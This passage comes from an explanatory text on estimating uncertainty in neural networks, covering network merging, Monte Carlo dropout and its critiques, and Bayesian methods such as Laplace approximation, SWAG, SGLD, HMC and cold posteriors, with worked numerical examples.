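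Merging more than two networks is harder. Lion and colleagues matched four networks to a fifth, but this did not align the four with one another. When they averaged all five in random proportions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26 points below the individual networks' accuracy. Matching all five jointly reduced the gap to the 15 points mentioned earlier.

*Git Re-Basin* includes a method for merging many networks that matches each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be a bad network before matching, and so a poor target. It instead merges eight networks in pairs, then merges the four results in pairs, and so on. This takes more computation, but every step matches one network to another rather than to an average of networks from different basins.

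### One prediction and no spread

Like a distilled student, a merged network gives only one prediction for each input. If it gives a class a probability of 60%, we can't tell whether the original networks all gave 60% or ranged from 30% to 90%. Keeping the original weights lets us measure that spread, but requires running all of the networks on each input. A later section describes another option, which is to fit a Gaussian distribution to the checkpoints and draw networks from it.

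Averaging weights within one run also leaves most of the dependence on the seed. SWA networks trained from different seeds each average over their own basin, and the procedure does not bring those basins together. Over three seeds on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of accuracy for VGG-16 was 0.12 points with SWA and 0.10 without it. For the wide residual network, it was 0.23 points with or without SWA. For the 164-layer network, it fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points with SWA, but three runs are too few to tell whether the reduction is real. Measuring how much SWA's predictions depend on the seed still requires several training runs with different seeds.

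## Using dropout to average over thinned networks

Dropout trains one set of weights that many smaller networks share. At prediction time, one can run the full network, which approximates an average over the smaller networks, or run a random sample of the smaller networks and see how much their predictions differ.

### How dropout works

Let p be the probability of keeping a unit. The dropout rate is 1 − p, the probability of switching it off. (Papers use the letter p for either one, so it is worth checking which they mean.) Each training step goes as follows:

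1. For every example in the minibatch, draw a mask that contains a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise for each unit.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its mask value, and divide it by p.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with the same mask.
4. Update the weights, and draw fresh masks for the next step.

At prediction time every unit stays on, with no rescaling. The division by p in step 2 keeps the average signal the same in training and prediction. For example, suppose an output unit adds contributions of 2 and 1 from two hidden units, with p = 0.5. During training, the contribution of a hidden unit that stays on doubles to 4 or 2, so the four equally likely masks give outputs of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 3, the same as the full network's output.

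In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented the method as a way to reduce overfitting. A unit cannot depend on one particular other unit if that unit may be missing at the next training step. Dropout improved their networks for vision, speech recognition, document classification and computational biology, and gave the best results of the time on many benchmarks.

### What the full network averages

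A network with K units that dropout can switch off contains 2^K thinned networks, one for each choice of which units to keep. With 1,000 such units, there are about 10^301 thinned networks, so almost none of them is ever used in a training step. The rest have usable weights only because they share them with the thinned networks that are trained.

If the network has a single layer of weights that produces the logits, the full network computes exactly the geometric pool of all the thinned networks. Under a mask m, the log probability of class c is its logit minus a normalising term:

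ln P(c | m) = z_c(m) − ln Σₖ exp z_k(m)

Geometric pooling averages each class's log probability over the dropout masks. For each mask, the log probability is the class's logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every class, so the average of that term disappears when the pooled probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The pooled probabilities therefore depend only on the average logits. Each logit is a sum of masked contributions, so its average over masks equals the logit of the full network.

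Suppose that the outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 are the differences between the logits of two classes. The four thinned networks then give the first class probabilities of 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998. Their geometric pool is 0.953, the same probability that the full network gives for a difference of 3. Their arithmetic average is 0.840, so the full network is more confident than that average.

In a deep network the match is only approximate, because a non-linear function's average output generally differs from its output for the average input. Suppose a ReLU unit receives contributions of 2 and −2, and dropout doubles the contributions it keeps. The four masks then give sums of 0, 4, −4 and 0, and outputs of 0, 4, 0 and 0. These outputs average 1, but the unit's output in the full network is 0. Srivastava and colleagues found in experiments that the full network can still be used in place of an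 average over sampled masks.

### Two dropout runs still differ

Dropout adds randomness to training, but it also averages over masks within one run. It does not average over starting weights, because all the thinned networks in a run share the same start and training history. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a small dropout network on a simple regression problem with 100 seeds. The mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156 between seeds.

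In a linear model, dropout can remove the dependence on the starting weights, though it does so by changing the loss. The two-weight model from the second section has one training example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, and ordinary training can end anywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Applying dropout to both inputs with p = 0.5 changes the expected squared error to

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

This loss has a single lowest point, at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. Training reaches it from every start if the learning rate falls slowly enough for the noise from the masks to average out. The prediction for the input (1, 0) is then 1/3, whereas averaging the ordinary model over random starts gave 0.5. With dropout, the loss of a deep network can still have many separate low points, so the trained network still depends on the seed.

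### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using the masks to measure uncertainty:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay.
2. Leave dropout on at prediction time, and run the new input through the network T times with fresh masks.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction. For a classifier, average the probabilities.
4. Use the variance of the T outputs as the model's uncertainty. For regression, add the variance of the noise in the outcome, which they write as 1/τ.

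In the example with contributions of 2 and 1, the outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. For any such linear unit,

variance = (1 − p)/p · (sum of the squared contributions)

The method needs only one training run and works with any network already trained with dropout. In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and made predictions far beyond them. The full network confidently predicted a senseless value. The average of the predictions made with different masks was just as wrong, but their spread grew with distance from the data. In another test, the researchers gradually rotated a picture of the digit 1. The network classified two of the intermediate pictures as a 5, but its predictions varied widely between masks, which would be a reason to ask a person to classify those pictures.

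Monte Carlo dropout had a better log loss than two earlier Bayesian methods on each of ten regression datasets, sometimes by a small margin. Deep ensembles later did better than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten, also measured by log loss.

### The argument from variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure as a form of variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to calculate with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Their family consists of weight matrices with random columns set to zero:

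Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each entry of zᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise

Here Mᵢ holds the trained weights of layer i, and a zero in zᵢ removes one unit's contribution to that layer. Each mask therefore gives one draw from the approximating distribution q(ω), where ω is the set of all weight matrices. This distribution is meant to approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions that is itself approximated by a network with random weights.

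They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Bringing q as close as possible to the posterior means minimising

−∫ q(ω) ln p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is the expected log loss on the training data, averaged over masks. Dropout training estimates it with one random mask per example. The second term keeps q close to the prior p(ω). For a Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a penalty on the squared weights and biases. After division by τN, where N is the number of training examples, the result is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay

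λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

where a larger l means a narrower prior. If the argument holds, people who trained with dropout and a suitable weight decay were already doing approximate Bayesian inference.

In this formula, doubling the dataset without changing λ or l halves the implied τ, which doubles the noise variance for no good reason. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this easy mistake by choosing τ on validation data and calculating λ from it.

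### Does more data reduce the uncertainty?

The variance formula for the linear unit doesn't contain the number of training examples. Training data can change the variance by changing the weights, but it doesn't change the distribution of the masks.

In the one-weight model from the first section, more data narrows the posterior but not the spread of dropout predictions. The measurements average 2.0, and with a flat prior the posterior standard deviation is 0.5 after four measurements and 0.0005 after four million. With dropout on the weight and p = 0.5, training settles at w = 1, so each pass predicts either 0 or 2. The standard deviation over masks is therefore 1 for both amounts of data.

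Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this objection. If training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged for any network. They admit that the duplicated dataset is somewhat contrived, but the result matters in practice for a program that learns by trial and error and uses its uncertainty to choose what to explore, because it could not distinguish an outcome it had observed once from one observed a thousand times. If the weight decay shrinks with N, as the variational derivation requires, the two distributions are no longer exactly equal, but the dropout rate still does not depend on the data.

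The usual reply is that the rate should be tuned too. One way is to try several rates and keep the one with the best log loss on validation data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, learn it by gradient descent instead. For a layer with K inputs and dropout rate r, they add this term to the average log loss, up to constant factors:

(1/N) · [½ l²(1 − r)‖M‖² − K · H(r)], with H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

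H is largest at r = 0.5, so it pushes the rate towards one half, and more strongly in wide layers. As N grows this push weakens, and the log loss drives the rate down. To get a slope for r, they replace each all-or-nothing choice by a number between 0 and 1 that says how much of the unit's signal to remove:

sigmoid([ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small t keeps most values close to 0 or 1. (The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.)

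Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread over masks also fell. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rates improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it comes to the exact answer.

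A hand calculation supports their caution. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives the best dropout rate for linear models and proves that it tends to zero as the data grow. For the one-weight model with a standard Gaussian prior and four measurements that average 2.0, its equations give a dropout rate of 0.17% and a standard deviation of 0.065, whereas the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.45. With 16 measurements the rate is practically zero, while the exact standard deviation is still 0.24. Learning the rate makes the uncertainty respond to data, but here the uncertainty vanishes after far too few measurements. Wide layers raise the rate, so the error in a large network could be quite different.

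Using the objective to select the dropout rate can also give a poor rate. In one set of experiments in the thesis chapter, with four hidden layers and an assumed noise precision of τ = 10, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but no dropout gave the better log loss on test data. With τ = 20 or 50, the objective and the test results agreed.

### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

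Even with a well-chosen dropout rate, the approximating distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, namely the trained weights and the versions of them with some entries set to zero. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a known function of the same form. They listed all 2^10 = 1,024 masked versions and none had the true weights, so Monte Carlo dropout gave them zero probability, unlike the Gaussian approximations they tried.

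Le Folgoc and colleagues also object to how the points are arranged. The masks produce separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and the positions of the peaks follow from setting weights to zero, whatever the data. The many peaks that Gal and Ghahramani expected in the predictions are therefore not a sign of a rich approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading the method as a change to the model, in which each weight is randomly included or left out. Training then finds a single best value for the weight and never updates the probability of including it, whereas Bayesian inference would update both.

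Requiring nonzero probability for the exact truth is a harsh standard, because a deep ensemble of five networks would fail it too. An approximation that fails it might still give useful predictions. The derivation has a more serious problem, because the KL divergence from a set of isolated points to a smooth posterior is infinite whatever the trained weights are, so there is nothing to minimise. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, but the thesis chapter acknowledges that the resulting bound gets looser as the Gaussians narrow and fails completely at zero width. Ghahramani, writing with Hron and Matthews in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, likewise concludes that the objective he and Gal proposed is ill-defined.

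### A comparison with Bayesian models

Whatever the theory, the estimates could still be good in practice. Djupskås and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on a problem simple enough to compare with two Bayesian models. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5. They then fitted three models:

- a Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution directly over functions
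- a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers, whose weights they sampled from the posterior
- a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.15 and masks at prediction time

The predictions of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while Monte Carlo dropout gave error bars of nearly the same width everywhere. On a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its estimated uncertainty was no higher there.

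Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout's error bars were flat for every seed they plotted, but the predictions differed between seeds, most of all where data were scarce. When they pooled networks from several seeds, the combined uncertainty grew in the gap in the data, much as it did in the Bayesian models. The resemblance was even closer when they pooled networks without dropout, which is an ordinary deep ensemble.

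The result seems to conflict with the carbon dioxide test, where the spread did grow away from the data. The variance formula suggests why both can happen. The spread over masks depends on the size of the contributions, which in a ReLU network tend to grow as an input moves far outside the training range but need not be larger in a gap in the middle. Gal and Ghahramani saw the spread level off when they used units whose output has an upper limit. They also used much bigger networks, with four or five layers of 1,024 units, and the thesis chapter reports that larger models give wider uncertainty away from the data. Djupskås and colleagues tested only small networks and call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method, but their study is still good reason not to trust a narrow error bar in a region without data.

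### Dropout in language models

Dropout has become less common where data are plentiful. The original rate was 0.5. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the report on LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, doesn't mention dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether leaving it out is right by pretraining BERT and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, at dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. They also tried early dropout, which switches dropout off after the first 35% of training.

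Models trained without dropout predicted text better than models trained with it. They also did better on a grammar test. After fine-tuning, they were better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. For the larger Pythia model, averaged over three seeds, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

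A model trained on each text only once has little chance to overfit, so dropout adds noise with little overfitting to prevent. The largest model processed only four passages per training step, which already makes the gradients noisy, so dropout may do more or less harm in ordinary pretraining. The finding doesn't extend to training with many passes over the same data. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on for fine-tuning, which took two or three passes. Dropout would be worth testing alongside a well-tuned weight decay for the repeated pretraining on small datasets described earlier.

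Monte Carlo dropout can't simply be added to a language model that was pretrained without dropout. Its weights were trained with every unit present, so switching units off at prediction time mostly measures how badly that disrupts the network.

### Practical checks

The dropout rate is the first setting to tune. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a search over rates and weight decays in which accuracy was best at rates between 8% and 18%, while weight decay made little difference. For estimating uncertainty, validation log loss is a better criterion than accuracy. Small networks usually need low rates. For example, Gal and Ghahramani used 5% and 0.5% for networks with 50 hidden units.

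A dropout rate that is too high for the network can make every input look uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) found that Monte Carlo dropout matched Bayesian networks on DNA and RNA sequences, but gave uncertain predictions for every cell when they classified cells by gene activity. This may be partly because the cell classifier had two layers of ten units and a dropout rate of 0.3, so each pass removed about three units per layer.

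Where dropout is placed determines which weights the uncertainty estimate covers. The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many image networks have it only before the last one, which treats all the earlier weights as certain. Dropping inputs is often a bad idea when there are only a few. Djupskås and colleagues did not drop inputs for this reason, and Concrete Dropout reduced the input layer's dropout rate to almost zero on all the standard regression datasets in its tests.

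Averaging over more masks reduces the sampling error. In the linear example, the standard deviation over masks is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the average of T passes has a standard error of 2.24/√T. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from T passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2(T − 1)).

| Passes | Standard error of the mean | Relative error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
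| 10 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 2% |

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. More passes give a more precise estimate of the spread over masks, but no information about what a network trained from another seed would have predicted.

Many programs use one switch for both dropout and batch normalisation. Putting the whole network into training mode therefore turns the masks on, but also makes batch normalisation use averages from the current batch, so a patient's prediction would depend on which other patients were in that batch. The safe method is to put the network into prediction mode and switch only the dropout layers back on. Two passes over the same input should then give different predictions, but changing the other inputs in the batch should not affect the prediction if the masks stay fixed.

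Dropout also affects the averages that batch normalisation stores. In the linear example, the masks leave the mean at 3 but add 5 to the variance. A batch normalisation layer receiving this signal stores the larger variance during training, which is right for Monte Carlo dropout but too large for the full network with dropout off. The study of astronomical spectra places dropout after each batch normalisation layer, so each dropout step affects the next batch normalisation layer but not the one before it. Anyone using the full network can check whether recomputing the stored averages with dropout off, as in the last step of SWA, improves the validation loss.

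## Putting a probability distribution on the weights

Ensembles and dropout both produce a set of plausible networks, but neither starts from a rule for how probable each network is. Bayes' rule, introduced in the first section, provides one. For a network with weights w and training data D, the posterior is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, p(D) is the rescaling constant, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the observed training answers. To make a prediction, Bayesian model averaging weights every network's prediction by that network's posterior probability:

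p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, equally probable before the data are seen, and the training data have probability 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The posterior probabilities of the settings are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the first setting gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery and the second gives 40%, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

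Ordinary training is closely related to this. The negative logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant, is

U(w) = total log loss on the training data − ln p(w)

For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, −ln p(w) is a weight decay penalty, so training with weight decay searches for a peak of the posterior. Bayesian averaging requires the whole posterior, but it is infeasible to add up the probabilities of all settings of a million weights. Practical methods therefore either fit a simpler distribution to the posterior or average the predictions of networks sampled from it.

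### When the spread over seeds is a posterior

The one-weight model from earlier predicts the same number w for every input. Suppose w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurements have noise of variance 1. After n measurements, the posterior has variance 1/(1 + n). With four measurements that average 2.0, the posterior mean is 8/5 = 1.6 and the standard deviation is √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Training with the matching weight decay ends at 1.6 from every initialisation, so an ensemble has no spread.

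In the two-weight model from the second section, by contrast, the trained networks are exact draws from the posterior if their starting weights are drawn from the prior. The model's only training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, without noise. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance t², the difference w₁ − w₂ has variance 2t² and is independent of the sum, so learning the sum gives no information about the difference. The posterior variance of w₁ is therefore t²/2. Gradient descent also leaves the difference unchanged, so w₁ has the same variance over seeds.

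An ensemble of linear models can therefore represent what the data leave undetermined, but it misses the uncertainty due to noise in the data. Randomised priors, also known as anchoring, correct this. Each member of the ensemble gets its own random starting weight w₀ from the prior and its own random noise eᵢ on the training targets, and training minimises

Σ (yᵢ + eᵢ − w)² + (w − w₀)²

The penalty pulls the weight towards its starting value instead of towards zero. In the one-weight model, the solution is w = (w₀ + Σ(yᵢ + eᵢ)) / (n + 1). Over many members, w has mean 1.6 and variance (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), the same as the posterior. Osband and colleagues proved that this method gives the posterior for any model that is linear in its weights.

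Very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights, but an ordinary ensemble of them still doesn't match a posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why. The spread over seeds depends on the kernel K, which describes how the outputs vary before training, and on the tangent kernel Θ, which describes how training changes them. The spread is a posterior only if one kernel is a multiple of the other. That holds in the two-weight model, but in a deep network K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ. The functions at initialisation therefore vary too little in the ways that training the earlier layers changes them.

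Their remedy is to add the missing variation by hand:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ of a member as usual.
2. Draw a separate random set of weights, and set its last layer to zero. Call it θ*.
3. Add the fixed function g(x) · θ* to the network's output, where g(x) is the gradient of the output at θ₀.
4. Train the network with this function in place, using noisy targets and a penalty towards θ₀ if the data are noisy.

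In the limit of infinite width, each member of the corrected ensemble trained with squared loss is an exact draw from the posterior whose prior has covariance Θ. For example, with one training input X and one test input x, let K be 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and let Θ be 2 at each and 0.8 between them. The variance at x is then 1.68 for the posterior with prior covariance Θ, 0.76 over ordinary seeds, and 0.75 for the posterior with prior covariance K, which corresponds to training only the last layer. He and colleagues prove that the three variances always come in this order, so the corrected ensemble is never more confident than an ordinary one in this limit.

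The corrected ensembles' lower confidence helped on some unfamiliar data. After training on the first 700,000 flights of 2008, they did slightly worse than ordinary ensembles at predicting delays for the flights that immediately followed, but better for flights later in the year. When ensembles trained on handwritten digits were also tested on pictures of letters, the corrected ones gave far fewer confident wrong answers. There was no clear difference on CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

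The correction doesn't solve the problem of separate basins in networks of ordinary width. Each member still settles near the bottom of one basin, and the fraction of runs that reach a given basin depends on the training procedure and may differ from the basin's posterior probability.

### A Gaussian for every weight

Variational inference, which the previous section introduced as a justification for dropout, also works with other approximating distributions q. The objective is still the expected total log loss under q plus a KL term that keeps q close to the prior. The most common choice for q gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes the standard algorithm, Bayes by Backprop:

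1. Draw a standard Gaussian number z for each weight.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σz, where σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). This keeps σ positive whatever the value of ρ.
3. Compute ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), which is an estimate of the objective from one draw.
4. Calculate its slopes for μ and ρ by ordinary backpropagation, and take a gradient step.

Writing the weight as μ + σz is the reparameterisation trick. The randomness is all in z, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so gradients can pass through to both. If the loss has slope g at the drawn weight, its slope is g with respect to μ and gz with respect to σ. For example, with μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, the weight is 1.2. If the loss has slope 3 there, its slopes with respect to μ and σ are 3 and 6, so a gradient descent step lowers the mean and narrows the Gaussian. The KL term limits this narrowing by penalising Gaussians much narrower than the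 prior.

A common mistake is to add the full KL term to the average loss per example. With N training examples, the program must also divide the KL term by N, as Chang's code does, or the prior gets N times too much weight.

The method doubles the number of values to learn, and each prediction needs several draws of the weights. Its typical failure comes from treating the weights as independent. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction in the two-weight model with t = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the target.

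| Input | Exact posterior | Best independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0), a new input | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, so in the posterior a high w₁ goes with a low w₂. Independent Gaussians can't represent this correlation. They have to be narrow to keep the sum near 1, which makes the prediction for the new input seven times too certain. Chang notes a similar failure in networks, where independent Gaussians can be badly overconfident for inputs between separated groups of training examples.

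In large networks, the gradients are noisy because they are computed at weights drawn far from the mean. With a million weights and σ = 0.01, a typical draw is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from the mean.

### Gaussians around a finished solution

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Near a minimum of U, it replaces U by a quadratic function with the same curvature, which amounts to replacing the posterior by a Gaussian:

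1. Train with weight decay until the network settles at weights ŵ.
2. Calculate the Hessian H of U at ŵ, the matrix of its second derivatives.
3. Use a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.

In the one-weight model, U is ½Σ(yᵢ − w)² + ½w², plus a constant. Its second derivative is n + 1, so the variance is 1/(n + 1). This is exact because U is quadratic.

The full matrix is far too large for most networks. With 11 million weights, it would have about 10¹⁴ entries. Gillis and Trappenberg say it is common either to approximate the matrix by products of much smaller ones or to apply the method only to the last layer. A last layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs has 5,120 weights, so its matrix has a manageable 26 million entries, but this approach treats all the earlier weights as certain. Keeping only the diagonal of H is even less demanding, but it brings back the error of the independent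 Gaussians in the table.

The curvature at one point can also be misleading. If the loss is almost flat at the bottom of a basin but rises steeply a little further out, the Gaussian will be too wide and many of the networks drawn from it will be poor. The Gaussian also covers only one basin, however accurate the matrix is.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) estimates the width of the distribution from how the weights move during training rather than from the curvature. Like stochastic weight averaging, it continues training at a constant learning rate, and it keeps running averages of each weight and of its square. The variance of a weight is its average square minus the square of its average. If a weight is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at three checkpoints, its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.0067. The full method also stores the last few checkpoints' deviations from the mean, so that weights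 that moved together during training also vary together in the networks it draws. If the network uses batch normalisation, each drawn network needs its own pass over training data.

SWAG takes little more compute than ordinary training, but the width of the Gaussian it fits depends on the learning rate. In the simple valley from the section on weight averaging, doubling the learning rate doubles the variance of the weights, even with the same data and prior. Like the Laplace approximation, SWAG covers one basin. MultiSWAG extends it by fitting a Gaussian to each of several separate runs.

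### Does ordinary SGD sample from a posterior?

With a suitable learning rate, the weights that SWAG records during training could be close to draws from the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that when SGD runs with a constant learning rate, the weights eventually follow a fixed distribution, and it adjusts SGD's settings to bring that distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

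In one dimension, the adjustment is a short calculation. Let the average loss have curvature h, and let the gradients of single examples have variance c. A minibatch of B examples has gradient noise of variance c/B, so the weight has a variance of ηc/(2Bh) at a small learning rate η. With a flat prior and N examples, the posterior variance is 1/(Nh). The two are equal when

η = 2B / (Nc)

For N = 50,000, B = 100 and c = 1, the learning rate should be 0.004.

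With more than one weight, a single learning rate is usually not enough to match SGD's variance to the posterior's. If the model describes the data correctly, the gradient noise in each direction has variance c = h, and SGD spreads equally far in all directions, with variance η/(2B). But the posterior variance 1/(Nh) is 100 times larger in a direction with curvature 0.01 than in one with curvature 1, so no choice of η can match both. An earlier version of the work, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), therefore also adjusts a preconditioning matrix, which gives different directions different step sizes.

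The argument applies to a quadratic valley with Gaussian noise and doesn't establish how often SGD should visit other basins. SGD also explores flat directions slowly. With a learning rate of 0.004 and a curvature of 0.01, the effect of the starting point takes about 1/(0.004 × 0.01) = 25,000 steps to fade. Most people also lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which removes the movement that was supposed to represent the posterior.

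### Langevin and Hamiltonian sampling

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds the right amount of noise deliberately:

w ← w − (a/2) · (slope of U) + √a · z

Here a is the step size and z is fresh standard Gaussian noise for each weight. A minibatch gives an estimate of the slope, and the error in that estimate enters the update in proportion to a. The added noise has size √a, so it dominates when the steps are small enough.

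Steps that are too large make the distribution too wide. In the one-weight model with four measurements, U has curvature 5, and even with exact gradients, a step size of a gives the weight a variance of 1/(5 · (1 − 5a/4)). The correct variance is 0.20. A step size of 0.04 gives 0.21, but a step size of 0.4 gives 0.40. Smaller steps reduce the error but explore more slowly, so successive networks are nearly identical. SGLD takes about as much computation per step as ordinary training. A cyclical version of SGLD repeatedly raises the step size to explore and lowers it to collect samples.

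Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) travels further between samples. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface U:

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion for many small steps, using the slope of U on the whole training set.
3. Compare the particle's total energy before and after. If it has risen by E, accept the new position with probability e^(−E), and otherwise keep the old one. If it has not risen, accept.

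An exact simulation would conserve energy, so a rise in energy measures the error from using finite steps. If the energy rises by 0.3, for example, HMC accepts the proposal 74% of the time. The acceptance test in the last step removes the bias that SGLD has, so HMC is certain to sample the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Nobody can tell in advance how long that is for a neural network.

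### Sixty million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC at a scale too large for practical use. They wanted a reference for how real posteriors behave and how closely methods that use less compute approximate them.

Their main network had 20 layers and learned from 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They removed data augmentation and batch normalisation, because both interfere with the definition of the likelihood, and replaced ReLU with a smooth function. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. They ran three independent chains on 512 of Google's TPU chips, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. The three chains took over 60 million epochs in total.

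The table compares the result with methods that need less compute. The corrupted pictures are CIFAR-10 test pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. "Same answer" is the share of ordinary test pictures on which a method and HMC choose the same class. HMC's own figure compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
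| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| Independent Gaussians | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% |
| Cyclical SGLD with momentum | 89.63% | 92.67% | 76.43% |

On ordinary images, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It also had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-100 and on classifying film reviews. The choice of prior mattered little, as long as its variance was not too small.

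On corrupted pictures, HMC was no better than one ordinary network and about six points worse than the ensemble. The cyclical sampler, which matched HMC most closely on ordinary pictures, also did worse than plain SGLD on corrupted ones. This may be because the posterior keeps most of the prior's width in directions that clean training pictures leave undetermined, and corrupting a picture can make the predictions depend on those directions. In support of this, Izmailov and colleagues found that narrowing the posterior made its predictions more robust to noise.

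Even this sampler may not have covered the whole posterior. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the three chains pooled varied hardly more than a single chain did, which suggests that the chains agreed on those predictions. But some weights differed greatly between chains, so the chains had not explored the same parts of weight space.

### Cold posteriors

The good results on ordinary pictures were a surprise, because a prominent study had found the opposite a year earlier. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, also sampled carefully from the posteriors of deep networks, and the averaged predictions were worse than those of one network trained with SGD. They improved a great deal when the researchers sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

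p_T(w | D) ∝ p(w | D)^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1

In the one-weight model, this multiplies the variance by T. With four measurements and T = 0.1, the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.02, as if the prior and each measurement had been counted ten times. Bayes' rule gives no reason to count evidence more than once, so if a cold posterior predicts better, something in the model must be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use a more accurate approximation of the true posterior would be if that posterior predicts poorly.

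Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation. It disappeared when they reran the earlier study's code without augmentation, and in their own test on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss. Augmentation trains the network on many versions of each picture, but the likelihood counts each picture only once. Augmented data arguably provide more evidence than the likelihood accounts for, and a lower temperature compensates.

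Another explanation is curation, since the people who build a dataset often discard pictures whose label is unclear. If three labellers must agree before a picture is kept, and each would choose a given label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. Each remaining label then counts as three, which corresponds to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/3. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that the study that proposed this explanation found it accounts for only part of the effect.

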